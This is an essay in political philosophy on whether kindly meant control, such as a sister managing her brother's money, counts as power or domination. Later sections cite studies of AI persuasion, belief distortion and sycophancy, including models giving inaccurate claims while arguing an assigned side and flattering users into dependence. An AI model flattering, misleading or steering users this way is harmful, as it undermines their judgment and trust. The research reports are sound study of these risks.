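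Abizadeh also objects to the words "would not otherwise do" in Dahl's definition. He imagines three small assassins pushing a car over a cliff when any two of them could have done it. Each contributes to the result, though no one assassin is necessary for it. The same can happen when the pressure is kindly meant. Suppose three daughters tell their father that they will stop visiting unless he gives up driving, and he would have given in to any two of them. No single daughter gets him to do what he would not otherwise have done, so by Dahl's definition none of them has exercised power over him, even though together they got him to stop driving.

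The result is even stranger for Ben and Ana. When Ben asks for a payment, Ana almost certainly makes it, and when he doesn't ask, she almost certainly doesn't. With Ben as A and Ana as B, *M* is close to 1, so Ben has almost the maximum power over his sister. His requests also come before her payments, which meets Dahl's requirement that the powerful person's act come before the response. Dahl illustrates this requirement with a company president whose every new policy turns out to have come from the head of sales. Someone who studied Ana's bank records and Ben's messages could conclude by the same reasoning that Ben was in charge.

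To measure Ana's power with Dahl's formula, we have to imagine her doing something she has never done. If she threatened to withhold the rent, the probability that Ben would stop playing the cello after nine might rise from 0.05 to 0.95, which gives her a score of 0.9. The formula allows hypothetical acts, but these figures would be guesses because the record contains no threats. Researchers who prefer observed behaviour to guesswork will tend to miss power that its holder uses only as others wish.

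### Measuring what someone could do

The sociologist Georg Karlsson proposed a measure that avoids this problem. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker 1964) compares it with Dahl's measure and three others. Karlsson defines A's power over B as the difference in B's utility (how good an outcome is from B's point of view) between the best and worst outcomes A could bring about, assuming that B makes the choices that are best for B. The relative power between them is A's power over B minus B's power over A.

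On an invented scale from 0 to 100 for how well off someone is, Ana might be able to move Ben anywhere between 10, homeless and hungry, and 90, comfortable and musical. Her power over him is the difference, 80. Ben might be able to move Ana between 65 and 75 by being charming or difficult, so his power over her is 10, which is 70 less than hers over him. Her power over him is still 80 even though she has kept him near 90 for years.

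Karlsson's formula doesn't require A to be able to make B worse off than B would have been alone, although Riker says that the object of power in Karlsson's definition is, intuitively, to inflict punishment. A rich aunt who can leave her nephew a fortune or nothing has a wide range over him, even if he has no claim to the money and was getting by well before he heard of her. The measure is therefore suitable for purely beneficial power.

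Its weakness is that it measures control over how well B's life goes rather than over what B does. A stranger with a knife has a wide range over everyone who passes him in the street, whereas a teacher who can make thirty pupils underline their headings in red has almost none. Yet most people would say the teacher has power over the pupils, even if not much.

*A mathematical theory of power* (2024) quotes a condition from the economist Samuel Bowles that is based on A's gain, whereas Lukes's 1974 definition was based on B's loss. Under Bowles's condition, A has power over B if A can use sanctions, or the threat of them, to affect B's actions in ways that further A's own interests, while B cannot do the same to A. Ana meets this condition although she profits from nothing she does, because she could threaten to stop paying the rent unless Ben painted her kitchen, and he has nothing comparable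 to threaten her with. The team doctor may not meet it, since he gains nothing by ordering concussed players off the pitch. But the condition is only sufficient, so the doctor could still have power over the player on some other ground.

### Power that relies on other people's help

All these tests consider only two people, but Ana couldn't do anything to Ben without the bank. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh proposes a definition of social power that can account for the bank's role. Within a given social structure, an agent's social power is the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, and either group may be empty. The bank assists Ana both when she pays the rent, which nobody resists, and when she blocks the purchase of a cello, which Ben may resist.

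Resistance is an optional part of Abizadeh's definition, but Ben appears in it only if he resists. When Ana pays the rent, the definition leaves him out, unless we count his request as a form of assistance. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, also objects that the definition turns every power of an agent into social power, presumably because someone who lifts a boulder without help or opposition would still satisfy it. He would define social power as the capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of some people, *thereby affecting* others, whom he calls patients. This change would include Ben as Ana's patient, whether he welcomes the payment, resents it or is unaware of it.

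This looks like an improvement as a definition of social power, but it is not enough by itself to test for power over people. The man who takes the last loaf has the shopkeeper's assistance and affects the next customer, but he doesn't have power over either of them. To distinguish affecting someone from having power over them, we would have to add something about control. Abizadeh provides part of what is needed when he says that an outcome shows someone's power only if that person favours it in some way. If a would-be leader orders people to march and they loudly refuse, she has caused them to do something they would not otherwise have done, but she hasn't exercised power. Similarly, if a client leaves her husband after a year of therapy, and the therapist neither wanted this nor saw it coming, the therapist has affected her life without controlling it.

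Pansardi argues, in a passage quoted by *Conversation analysis and power*, that power to and power over both consist in changing someone else's incentive structure and obtaining an outcome. This covers a teacher who can fail a pupil, and it covers the willing drivers, because a fine changes the incentives of everyone on the road. But a bakery that halves the price of bread also changes the incentives of a whole town, and a therapist who helps a man see that he is still afraid of his father may change no reward or penalty. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that people depend on one another as much as she claims, but he regards this as a discovery about the world, not about the concept of power. He concludes that we need a narrower formulation of power over and a richer vocabulary for the other things people do to each other.

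### Teachers, parents and therapists

Thomas Wartenberg, from whom Lukes took his examples of beneficial power, offers a richer vocabulary of this kind. In *The Forms of Power* (1990), he points out that a teacher's power to give grades depends on people outside the classroom, such as parents, employers and admissions officers, who treat the grades as important. Dahl could frighten Jones with a failing grade only because other people would hold it against Jones. Ana's power similarly depends on the bank clerks and on the landlord who would evict Ben for not paying rent.

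Wartenberg calls power *transformative* when its holder uses it to increase the abilities of the person under it, with the aim of making the power unnecessary. His model is a mother's care for her child, and he extends it to teaching and therapy. A mother decides when her four-year-old may cross the road. She holds his hand, then makes him tell her when it is safe, and one day lets him cross alone. At first she plainly has power over him, because she can stop him whenever she likes, even if he objects. If he learns to cross safely, she no longer needs to stop him by the time he is ten.

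A person's aim determines what kind of power they have over someone, but not whether they have it. A mother who wanted to keep her son dependent forever could hold his hand just as tightly as one who wanted him to become independent. Wartenberg's work therefore supports a broad definition of power over others that includes both harmful and transformative power. Ana's power over Ben isn't transformative, because nothing she does is meant to make him better at managing his money.

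The aim of making one's power unnecessary is hard to verify from outside, and people may be mistaken about whether they have it. A therapist in the twelfth year of weekly sessions can sincerely say that she is working towards the day when her client no longer needs her. Plenty of beneficial power also has no such aim. Seat-belt laws, for example, are not meant to teach drivers so well that the laws can be repealed.

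Some people will also always need help, however skilfully others give it. A man with advanced dementia will not take back control of his bank account. If benevolent power were acceptable only when it was expected to end, his daughter's control over his money would be suspect for as long as he lived. In *Respect* (2003), the sociologist Richard Sennett objects to the liberal habit of treating dependence as childish and shameful in an adult. Sennett, who spent part of his childhood in a Chicago housing project, recognises that help can humiliate people. But he attributes much of the humiliation to how others give the help, and especially to whether those who receive it have any say in its terms.

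Even if we accept Sennett's defence of dependence, the daughter still decides what her father can buy, so she has power over him on almost any of the tests above. Sennett gives us a reason not to hear that as an accusation. It is doubtful that his defence extends to Ben, since Ben is of sound mind and could manage without the arrangement, and nobody seems to have asked him about its terms.

The usual form of this broad view comes from the philosopher Amy Allen, who treats power over others as one kind of "power to", the capacity to impose one's will on them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* adopts her scheme. People with power over others can constrain their choices, intentionally or not, so that those others act as they otherwise would not. This power isn't always bad, and domination and oppression are the kinds that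 unjustly harm people. Lukes's definition of domination requires only harm to people's interests, not injustice, but on either definition we can say that Ana has power over Ben without first settling whether she wrongs him.

### Taylor's case for keeping interests in the definition

The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Lukes quotes on pages 113 and 114, would object that such a broad concept isn't worth having. Taylor says there is no reason to speak of power or domination if something outside me changes me without conflicting with any desire, purpose, aspiration or interest of mine. For example, people generally come to like the foods they ate as children. If this meant that our culture dominates us, then everything else that formed us would dominate us too, and the word "domination" "would lose all useful profile".

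The tests above give Taylor's view a lot of support. They tend to count the doctor who gives advice, the bakery that sells cheap bread, and the stranger who buys the last loaf as having power over others, and each time we have had to add a condition to exclude them. A single condition about interests would exclude them all. It would also explain why we want the concept of power over others. People ask who has power over them because they want to know what threatens them, and nothing does if nothing they want or need is at risk. If Ana does exactly what Ben asks, and it is good for him, it is hard to see what anyone learns by hearing that she has power over him.

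Taylor's condition differs from the 1974 definition because it covers desires and purposes as well as interests. The state therefore has power over a reluctant driver even though the seat belt may save his life, and the doctor has power over the concussed player. Ana exercises power whenever she refuses Ben something he wants, however wise her refusal. The condition excludes only cases in which none of these is thwarted.

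One reply is that Taylor has shown something about domination, not about power over people. Taylor was criticizing Michel Foucault, who saw power almost everywhere, and he writes "power/domination" as if the two were one thing. Lukes uses the passage to explain what domination adds to power over others, and it works well for that purpose, since we need a word for impositions and "domination" is that word.

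The food example also fails to show that a lack of opposition is what matters. Nobody decides what a culture eats, so nobody has power over the children who grow up with its tastes. If a father could choose which foods his daughter would love for the rest of her life, we would say he had remarkable power over her, even if the foods were good for her. A test of control can therefore exclude the example without mentioning interests. As Lazar notes, some writers think social structures can also have power over people. They would need another way to exclude childhood tastes, or would have to accept that these are an effect of power.

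Taylor may be right that people usually take the word "power" to imply something bad. *The four dimensions of power* finds the same tendency in everyday speech but denies that power is inherently malign, and it cites Aristotle's classification of governments. Aristotle called rule by one man monarchy when it was virtuous and tyranny when it was malign. The monarch and the tyrant rule differently, but it would be strange to say that only the tyrant has power over his subjects.

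We do learn something when we hear that Ana has power over Ben. A lender deciding whether to give Ben a loan would want to know that Ana can stop the repayments, even if she has never stopped a payment against Ben's wishes. The lender is asking what she can do, while Taylor's condition concerns changes that have actually happened.

Someone sympathetic to Taylor could accept all this and revise the condition, so that A has power over B when A *could* thwart something B wants or needs, or might come to want. That covers Ana, the team doctor and the state with its seat-belt law. It leaves out a servant who can only carry out orders, which seems right. But it brings Taylor very close to the hypothetical reading of Weber, since being able to thwart what someone might want is much the same as being able to prevail if they resisted. The two views would then nearly agree about benevolent power, because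 on both Ana would have power over Ben even if she never refused him anything.

Some parents might want their daughter to become a surgeon without ever forbidding her anything. From the time she can talk, they give her toy stethoscopes, take her to meet surgeons, and let the subject drop whenever she mentions dancing. At eighteen she wants to be a surgeon more than anything else, and she may well be happy as one. Her parents have thwarted none of her desires, and they have no need to, because they did so much to shape them. It is hard to decide whether they had power over her by asking what she would have wanted without their influence, because a child whom nobody had influenced would have no view about surgery, and another family would have influenced her in a different way.

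## What it shows when nobody objects

The would-be surgeon has never objected to what her parents did, and Ben has never objected to Ana's control of his money. Ben may say nothing because he is content. He may have complaints but see no use in taking them to Ana, the one person who can pay his rent. Or Ana may have told him so often that he is hopeless with money that he no longer wants to handle it.

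Lukes reprints a longer list from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who asked why people comply with domination that hurts their interests. Some are resisting covertly, and some get enough in return or go along for the sake of something else they value, such as esteem. Others don't know their true interests, perhaps because they have never come across another way of thinking. Some comply because of force or inertia, and most lack the means to rebel. Several of these explanations can be true at once. Ben might enjoy the convenience and still dread the quarrel he would have to start if he wanted his card back.

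Ana controls the account whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters for judging whether her power is as kind as it looks. Depending on the explanation, she may also have power over what Ben wants, which the bank knows nothing about.

### Three places to look for power

Lukes's three dimensions of power differ in what a researcher has to look for. For the first, it is decisions. When Dahl studied New Haven in the 1950s, he recorded whose proposals succeeded and whose failed, and considered the people with the largest share of successes the most influential.

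Bachrach and Baratz added a second dimension of power, which covers demands that never reach a decision. In Baltimore, they found that the mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands by making appointments and setting up task forces. But to identify this kind of power, they still needed to find a grievance, even a hidden one. If a researcher found none, they presumed that people agreed with the existing arrangements, and they suggested that perhaps only a philosopher could say whether universal acquiescence was genuine.

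Power in Lukes's third dimension shapes people's beliefs and wants so that they have no grievance. They may be unable to imagine an alternative, or they may think the present order is natural or even ordained by God for their benefit. The means are often ordinary, such as upbringing and control over information. Institutions can produce this result by carrying on as usual, without anyone having decided on it. A latent conflict remains between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of the people subject to this power, who may be unaware of those interests.

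Ana could use power over Ben in all three ways. She could refuse to give the account back when he asks. She could change the subject whenever he seems about to ask. Or she could lead him to believe that people like him always need someone to manage their money, so he never thinks to ask.

The surgeon's parents used the third method, but possibly to her benefit. In 2005 Lukes reserved "third dimension" for cases where such shaping misleads people and works against their interests, so her parents' influence might not qualify. They still had a good deal of control over what she came to want.

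### The air in Gary

The study Lukes relies on most is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson wanted to know why some American cities took so long to make an issue of their dirty air. He compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

US Steel had built Gary, and the town owed its prosperity to the company. According to Crenson, for a long time nobody raised the subject of air pollution because people expected the company to react badly. When activists did raise it, executives would agree that pollution was terrible, then do nothing to help or hinder them. One activist thought an open fight might have accomplished something. Gary eventually passed a pollution ordinance, largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and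 Crenson argues that US Steel influenced its contents without taking any action on it. A researcher who counted victories in open disputes would have credited few to US Steel.

Gary also had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party, so the two-city comparison can't isolate the effect of US Steel. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that pollution tended to get less political attention where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept quiet about the issue. These findings are still correlations, but they make it less likely that Gary was an exception.

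The pluralists objected that nobody can study what doesn't happen. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many alternatives that did not occur, and that an outsider who decides which of them matter is likely to bias the results. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, we can't tell whether power has stopped them or the theory is wrong.

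Lukes replied that even if it is hard to show that someone exercised power, it doesn't follow that nobody did. He also thought that researchers could overcome this difficulty by giving grounds for believing that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and by explaining how A prevented this. Crenson does both. People generally don't want to be poisoned, and similar people in neighboring East Chicago acted thirteen years sooner. The company's reputation and evasiveness explain the delay. This is a good answer to Polsby, because Crenson identifies the non-event worth explaining by comparison with East Chicago, not by his own preferences.

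The case depends on Lukes's stated assumption that cleaner air would not have cost the residents their jobs. If jobs were at risk, some residents may have kept quiet because they had decided their wages were worth the smoke. Lukes argues that even then, their best interest lay in having both clean air and jobs, which would have required pollution controls across the United States so that no town lost out. Gary also had activists with an open grievance, so the study is better evidence that people saw no use in objecting than that power had shaped what they wanted. Lukes places it on the border between the second and third dimensions of power.

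Crenson's method also works only when people lack something they would want. Suppose US Steel had cut its smoke before anyone complained. People in Gary would have been just as quiet, and the company could still have polluted the air whenever it liked, but a comparison with East Chicago would not have revealed its power.

### What Ben would choose on his own

Lukes defines B's real interests as what B would choose independently of A's power. Applying that test should show whether B is being harmed despite not objecting. For Ben, we might approximate it by letting him manage the account for six months. If he manages it well and wants to keep it, he probably had an interest in controlling it all along, despite seeming content, but if he manages it well and still hands it back, he probably does prefer the arrangement.

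Experiments like this are seldom possible with whole societies, so Lukes looks for indirect evidence. He considers what people do when the apparatus of power relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and how they respond to chances of escape. In India, lower castes often rose by adopting Brahmin customs, which the caste system in theory forbade. This casts doubt on the idea that the system rested on shared values, though a critic could say that people who climb a hierarchy accept it. Lukes therefore puts more weight on the mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. In 2005 he added Martha Nussbaum's example of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference.

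Yet the converts and the women in these groups had come under new influences. Lukes reports that the critic Ted Benton asked how we can know that enough of A's power has gone, or that some third party C has not taken A's place. Benton also objected that the outside observer still chooses the conditions under which B's choice will count. If those conditions include a completely different upbringing, it is unclear whether the person choosing would still be B.

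This last objection matters most when A has shaped nearly everything B knows. Suppose Ana brought Ben up, chose his school and is still his main source of news. Having the bank card for six months would free him from her control of the account, but not from the influence of thirty years of her opinions. If he panicked and gave the card back, that might reflect a settled preference or a childhood in which nobody let him buy anything. We can't remove all of Ana's influence and then ask Ben what he thinks, because it has shaped most of how he thinks.

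We can still ask narrower questions. Would Ben want the arrangement if he saw the full accounts, or after a year of practice with a small budget? The answers could show that his contentment depends on a mistake or on inexperience, though they would not reveal what he would want if nobody had influenced him. Lukes retreats similarly in 2005, saying that there is no canonical set of real interests and that what counts as one depends on the purpose and framework of the explanation, which the researcher has to justify. That makes the test more usable, but two careful researchers could then disagree about whether Ben is harmed even though he doesn't object.

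In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) apply a comparable test to AI. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses policies in small groups. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models, and compared the changes in opinion on 65 proposals with those in four earlier polls. They found a positive association on average, but none among people who had talked to the models about travel. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar results may come from different mechanisms.

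The comparison is informative partly because the polls took place between 2019 and 2023, before chatbots were a common source of political information. If citizens, experts and the writers of briefing papers all came to rely on the same few models, a new poll would no longer measure what people think independently of those models.

### The charge of condescension

Marxists said that workers who failed to see their own interests had false consciousness, and critics have accused Lukes of reviving the idea. The political scientist Colin Hay complained that it makes ordinary people out to be dupes, while an enlightened academic discerns their genuine interests from an ivory tower. On this view, the critic of power behaves much like Ana when she decides that Ben should have outgrown music.

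Lukes answers that a critic can speak of false consciousness without claiming privileged access to the truth. He uses the term for what results when someone has the power to mislead, whether by censorship and disinformation or by making arrangements that people could change look natural. Noticing that this happens is hardly condescending. John Stuart Mill thought it helped keep women in subjection, and he also pointed out that more and more women saw through it. Lukes adds that such power is never more than partly effective. He quotes Susan Bordo's observation that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know exactly what their culture rewards and act accordingly.

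The reply answers the charge of paternalism, since a person can identify someone's mistake without overriding their choice. If a friend tells Ben that his balance is twice what Ana says it is, Ben is as free as before and better informed. Paternalism begins when someone uses the mistake as a reason to decide for him.

It is less helpful where there is no false belief to correct. The surgeon's ambition may rest on accurate information about surgery, and a critic who says she ought to have been a dancer is offering an opinion about the good life. False beliefs also don't always harm the people who hold them. Leiter argues in *How Are Ideologies False?* that, for Marx, ideological beliefs are false in the specific sense that they are not in the interests of those who accept them. But if Ana understates Ben's balance so that he will save, and he ends up glad of the savings, his false belief may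 have served him well, even though she still steered him by controlling what he knew.

### When the persuader picks the reasons

Ana might steer Ben using only true statements and good arguments. Lukes was torn about whether rational persuasion of this kind counts as power.

The case for calling persuasion power grows stronger as the persuader gains control over which reasons are available. When Ana shows Ben last winter's gas bill, he can look for other bills or ask a neighbour what heating costs. But if everything he reads about heating comes through her, he may judge each argument freely and still reach the conclusion she wants. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this among people writing with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured particular views. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they could evaluate.

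Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far AI can move opinion by argument. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, and the researchers told the model which side to argue for. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points, and they estimated 15.9 points for a system designed to be as persuasive as possible. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

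The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims. This resembles rational persuasion, except that the more persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. In the maximally persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The inaccuracies don't seem to explain the persuasion, because instructing one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Participants appear to have responded to the amount of evidence, and few people can check twenty-two claims in a nine-minute chat. Their agreement was sincere, but whoever wrote the model's instructions had chosen the position it argued for.

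Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, so Dahl's measure of power would be 0.197 across the group. The strategy that relied on information about the issue had changed attitudes most in earlier work, but it increased signatures least. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models mostly got people to do something they agreed with but would not otherwise have done. People could also close the window at any point, so the models could influence them but could not overcome a refusal.

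### Consent before, during and after

Ben might have agreed to the arrangement before it began, be content with it now, or look back on it in ten years and be glad. People tend to call all of these consent, but any one can occur without the others.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a study in which 20 students gave tasks to an AI agent, a system that carries out actions for its user. They generally rated the results as successful. But all 20 identified the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, even though most of them thought the email was adequate or good.

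Consent can also remain binding after the person regrets giving it. If Ben willingly signed the bank's forms and now regrets it, he still can't take back control unless Ana agrees. His consent is relevant to whether she wrongs him and whether she is acting paternalistically, but it doesn't reduce her power, which it helped to create.

Ben's present contentment is evidence of his preferences, but only weak evidence of how he would feel if he had other options. His continued requests for money are even weaker evidence. Lukes describes a reading of Antonio Gramsci in which workers consent to capitalism when they act as if they could improve their lives within it, whatever they feel. Ben would consent in that sense every time he asked Ana to pay a bill, but he has no other way to pay it. He could also accept her control but resent how she uses it, which Lukes thinks is quite possible. Republicans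 would add that even if Ben were wholeheartedly content, this would not enable him to check what Ana does.

Later endorsement looks more reliable, since the person has lived with the results, but the power may have shaped the standards by which she judges them. If the surgeon thanks her parents at forty, they are also the people who brought her up to admire surgeons. Her thanks would be stronger evidence if she had spent some years among people who thought little of the profession.

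### What users' approval shows

Companies that make AI assistants collect many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what can be inferred from some of the approval. The researchers used AI models to screen and classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. For instance, an assistant might confirm a delusion, declare whether a user's partner is a bad person, or write a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

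Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though Sharma and colleagues note that this would mean about 76,000 a day for a service with a hundred million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that actions had been distorted appeared in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because a distortion was counted only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

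A separate sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The share was also above the baseline when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below it when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret.

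That difference suggests that people's approval depends on which harms they can notice. Someone who sends an ill-judged message soon hears back from the recipient, whereas someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may feel that he finally understands his life. So although a high rating is good evidence that a user was pleased at the time, it doesn't reliably show that the conversation did him good.

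The absence of objections isn't evidence of harm either. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and some users who asked what to do may have received excellent advice. The people who leave ratings are not a random sample, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Experiments provide part of this missing evidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants rated flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, even though talking to it about a personal conflict left them less willing to repair the relationship.

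People can also approve of something despite being warned about it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people wrote about their political opinions and saw an AI version of what they had written. Without any warning, 57.8% strictly preferred the AI's version, and warnings that AI might make their opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on this preference. Some of them may have knowingly accepted a little distortion in return for clearer prose, and an outsider would need to justify calling that false consciousness.

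Harm to users doesn't always indicate power over them. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, so the users were often leading the assistant. Conversely, an assistant that steered people towards true beliefs and choices they valued would not appear in these figures, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to users rather than by what the assistant could do to them.

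## The benevolent master and freedom as non-domination

Republican philosophers judge how free a person is by what others could do to him, whether or not they do it. Their standard example is a slave whose master is kind to him for his whole life. The master lets him work, travel and marry as he pleases and never punishes him. Roman republicans held that even this slave was unfree, because he lived in the relationship they called *dominatio*. Pettit (2024) agrees in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. The slave can walk to market only because his master is content to let him.

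Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, treat kindly husbands under nineteenth-century marriage law in the same way. They accept that someone with a kindly master may be better off than someone with a cruel one, but they hold that both suffer domination in the same sense. (From here on, "domination" has its republican meaning unless Lukes's name is attached to it.)

Hardly anyone would call the slave free, but our horror at the buying and selling of human beings could explain that judgment. Ana can't sell Ben, so to show that she makes him unfree, republicans need an argument that doesn't depend on the other evils of slavery. Pettit offers one by comparing three theories of freedom.

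### Open doors and doorkeepers

Hobbes thought that a person is free in a choice unless something stops him from doing what he wants to do. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that on any such view, a prisoner who longs to leave could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin compared options to doors and held that a person is free only if all of them are open, including those he doesn't want to use. Pettit accepts this and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut a door at will. If there is one, the person gets through only because the doorkeeper lets him, and the doorkeeper has what Pettit calls standby control.

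Every option is open to Ben, but Ana could close any of them. Lovett and Pettit say that for Ben to be free, his options would have to stay open even if his preferences or Ana's changed. Berlin's prisoner shows why Ben's freedom shouldn't depend on his own preferences. It would also be strange if it depended on Ana's, because he could then make himself free by charming her.

A follower of Berlin could reply that the prison door stays locked however the prisoner feels, while a doorkeeper in a good mood does leave the door open. That is true, and republicans don't deny that Ben can buy what he likes. But they think freedom requires that he can buy it regardless of what Ana wants, and they think he can't.

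Nor do they claim that kind people are likely to turn nasty. The chance that B interferes with A is

P(B wants to interfere) × P(B succeeds, if B wants to)

Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that Ana will want to block one of Ben's payments, and she would certainly succeed, so the chance that she blocks it is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Carl has a spiteful brother who wants to block half his payments, but the bank's safeguards stop 98% of attempts, so Carl's chance of a blocked payment is 0.5 × 0.02, which is also 0.01. If only the frequency of interference mattered, the two men would be equally free. Lovett and Pettit would rate Carl freer, because they want the chance of interference to be low whatever the other person wants. Ben may well have the happier family life, but his payments are safe only while Ana doesn't want to block them.

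### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit defines dominating power in *Republicanism* (1997, p. 52) as something one person has over another to the extent that he has a capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Gädeke calls this definition seminal in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019).

In Pettit's later work, interfering with someone means removing one of their options, replacing it with a worse one, or misrepresenting it. Ana has the capacity to interfere with Ben in all three ways because she could do so with little difficulty or danger to herself.

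In Pettit's view, a reward that someone can turn down isn't interference, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones as they were. A rich aunt who offers her nephew a fortune if he studies law therefore doesn't interfere with him, though she may influence him a good deal. But a benefit that someone can't refuse does reduce their freedom, even if they welcome it. If Ana swapped Ben's cello for a better one while he was out, she would interfere with his choice of instrument. Pettit also warns that people without food, housing or medical care may have to depend on philanthropy, which can expose them to domination.

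The definition covers only choices that the other person is able to make. Ben can't afford a Stradivarius, so Ana doesn't dominate him in the choice to buy one. A man with advanced dementia may no longer be able to compare pension plans, no matter who controls his money. If he can still choose between soup and a sandwich, his daughter might dominate him in that choice but not in the choice of a pension. Pettit is mostly concerned with what he calls the basic liberties, such as speech, movement, association, and owning and trading property, which everyone can exercise at the same time. Ben's use of his own bank account is fairly central to these liberties.

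### What "arbitrary" means

Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that an arbitrary power of interference is an unchecked one, which is different from a power of arbitrary interference. Republicans have never used "arbitrary" in just the everyday sense of whimsical or unreasoned, so Ana's power can be arbitrary even though her decisions are neither.

However, Pettit has changed his account of what counts as a check. In 1997 he held that power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people subject to it (p. 55). Kelly (1999), reviewing the book, explains that the relevant interests are those people judge that they share with one another. So Ana could not have defended a refusal by appealing to a theory of the good life that Ben rejects. Critics complained that the definition still depended on a view about which interests are the right ones.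 Pettit replied in 2006 that he meant interests people are ready to avow, whether or not those interests deserve to be avowed. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt, 2015) reports that Pettit began to describe domination as "alien control" in 2008. In *On the People's Terms* (2012, pp. 57–58), Pettit preferred the term "uncontrolled power", meaning power that the people subject to it do not control.

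The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pettit was already writing about controls on page 55 of the earlier book, so this was partly a change of emphasis. But the change can still decide whether benevolent power dominates. Suppose a court appoints a supervisor for Ben's account. She knows him well, reverses any decision of Ana's that goes against interests he would readily avow, and never makes a mistake. But Ben can't instruct her, dismiss her or appeal to her. The supervisor forces Ana to track Ben's interests, so on the 1997 wording Ana's power over him might no longer be arbitrary. On the 2012 wording it still dominates him, because he has no more control over his money than before. Blunt reads even the older definition in the stricter way, and says that interference can be in people's interests and still be arbitrary if they have no control over it.

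Ana's kindness alone would not be enough on either wording, because it doesn't force her to do anything. Pettit (2012, p. 63) insists that the checks on power must come from outside the powerful person, unless something inside her, such as a deep neurosis, disables her. If Ana were so terrified of refusing people that she could not turn Ben down, she would lack the capacity to interfere. If she has merely resolved never to interfere, she keeps that capacity. A neurosis could therefore make Ben freer while a good conscience could not. This is odd, but Pettit's reason is that a conscientious sister still decides whether to pay, and Ben still depends on her decision.

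### Good ends and public rules

In 2017, Samuel Arnold and John Harris defended Pettit's earlier position. On their view, which they call interest substantivism, power is not arbitrary if it tracks what is good for everyone as citizens. If institutions reliably held a benevolent ruler to the public good, he would apparently not dominate his subjects, even if they had no say in what he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. The first, from Frank Lovett, is that the concern with domination might collapse into a concern with the common good. The second is that people disagree about the common good, so those who lose the argument will experience the ruler's decisions as someone else's will.

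Lovett (2012), by contrast, argues in *What counts as arbitrary power?* that arbitrariness is a matter of procedure, not substance. In his work of that period, power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. The people under it need not have made the rules or be able to change them. Suppose the bank published a rule requiring Ana to pay for anything Ben asks for, unless it would use up the heating money, and an independent ombudsman enforced it. Ben would have had no part in writing the rule, but he would know what he was entitled to and wouldn't need to keep his sister in a good mood. For Lovett, this would be enough to make her power non-arbitrary.

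Lovett accepted an uncomfortable consequence of this view, that a privileged group might not dominate others if it wrote down its privileges and let impartial judges enforce them. He was willing to say that even apartheid might cease to be domination if its officials kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still be oppressive. He thought we had other words for condemning it. He also thought that if domination simply meant the absence of democracy, it would be trivial to argue that democracy reduces domination.

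Blunt answers Lovett with the example of a gunman who says "your money or your life" and whose accomplice will hit him if he shoots anyone who has paid. The rule is public and enforced, so the victim can plan with some confidence, but he is plainly still in their power. Blunt concludes that Lovett has overlooked the power to set the rules.

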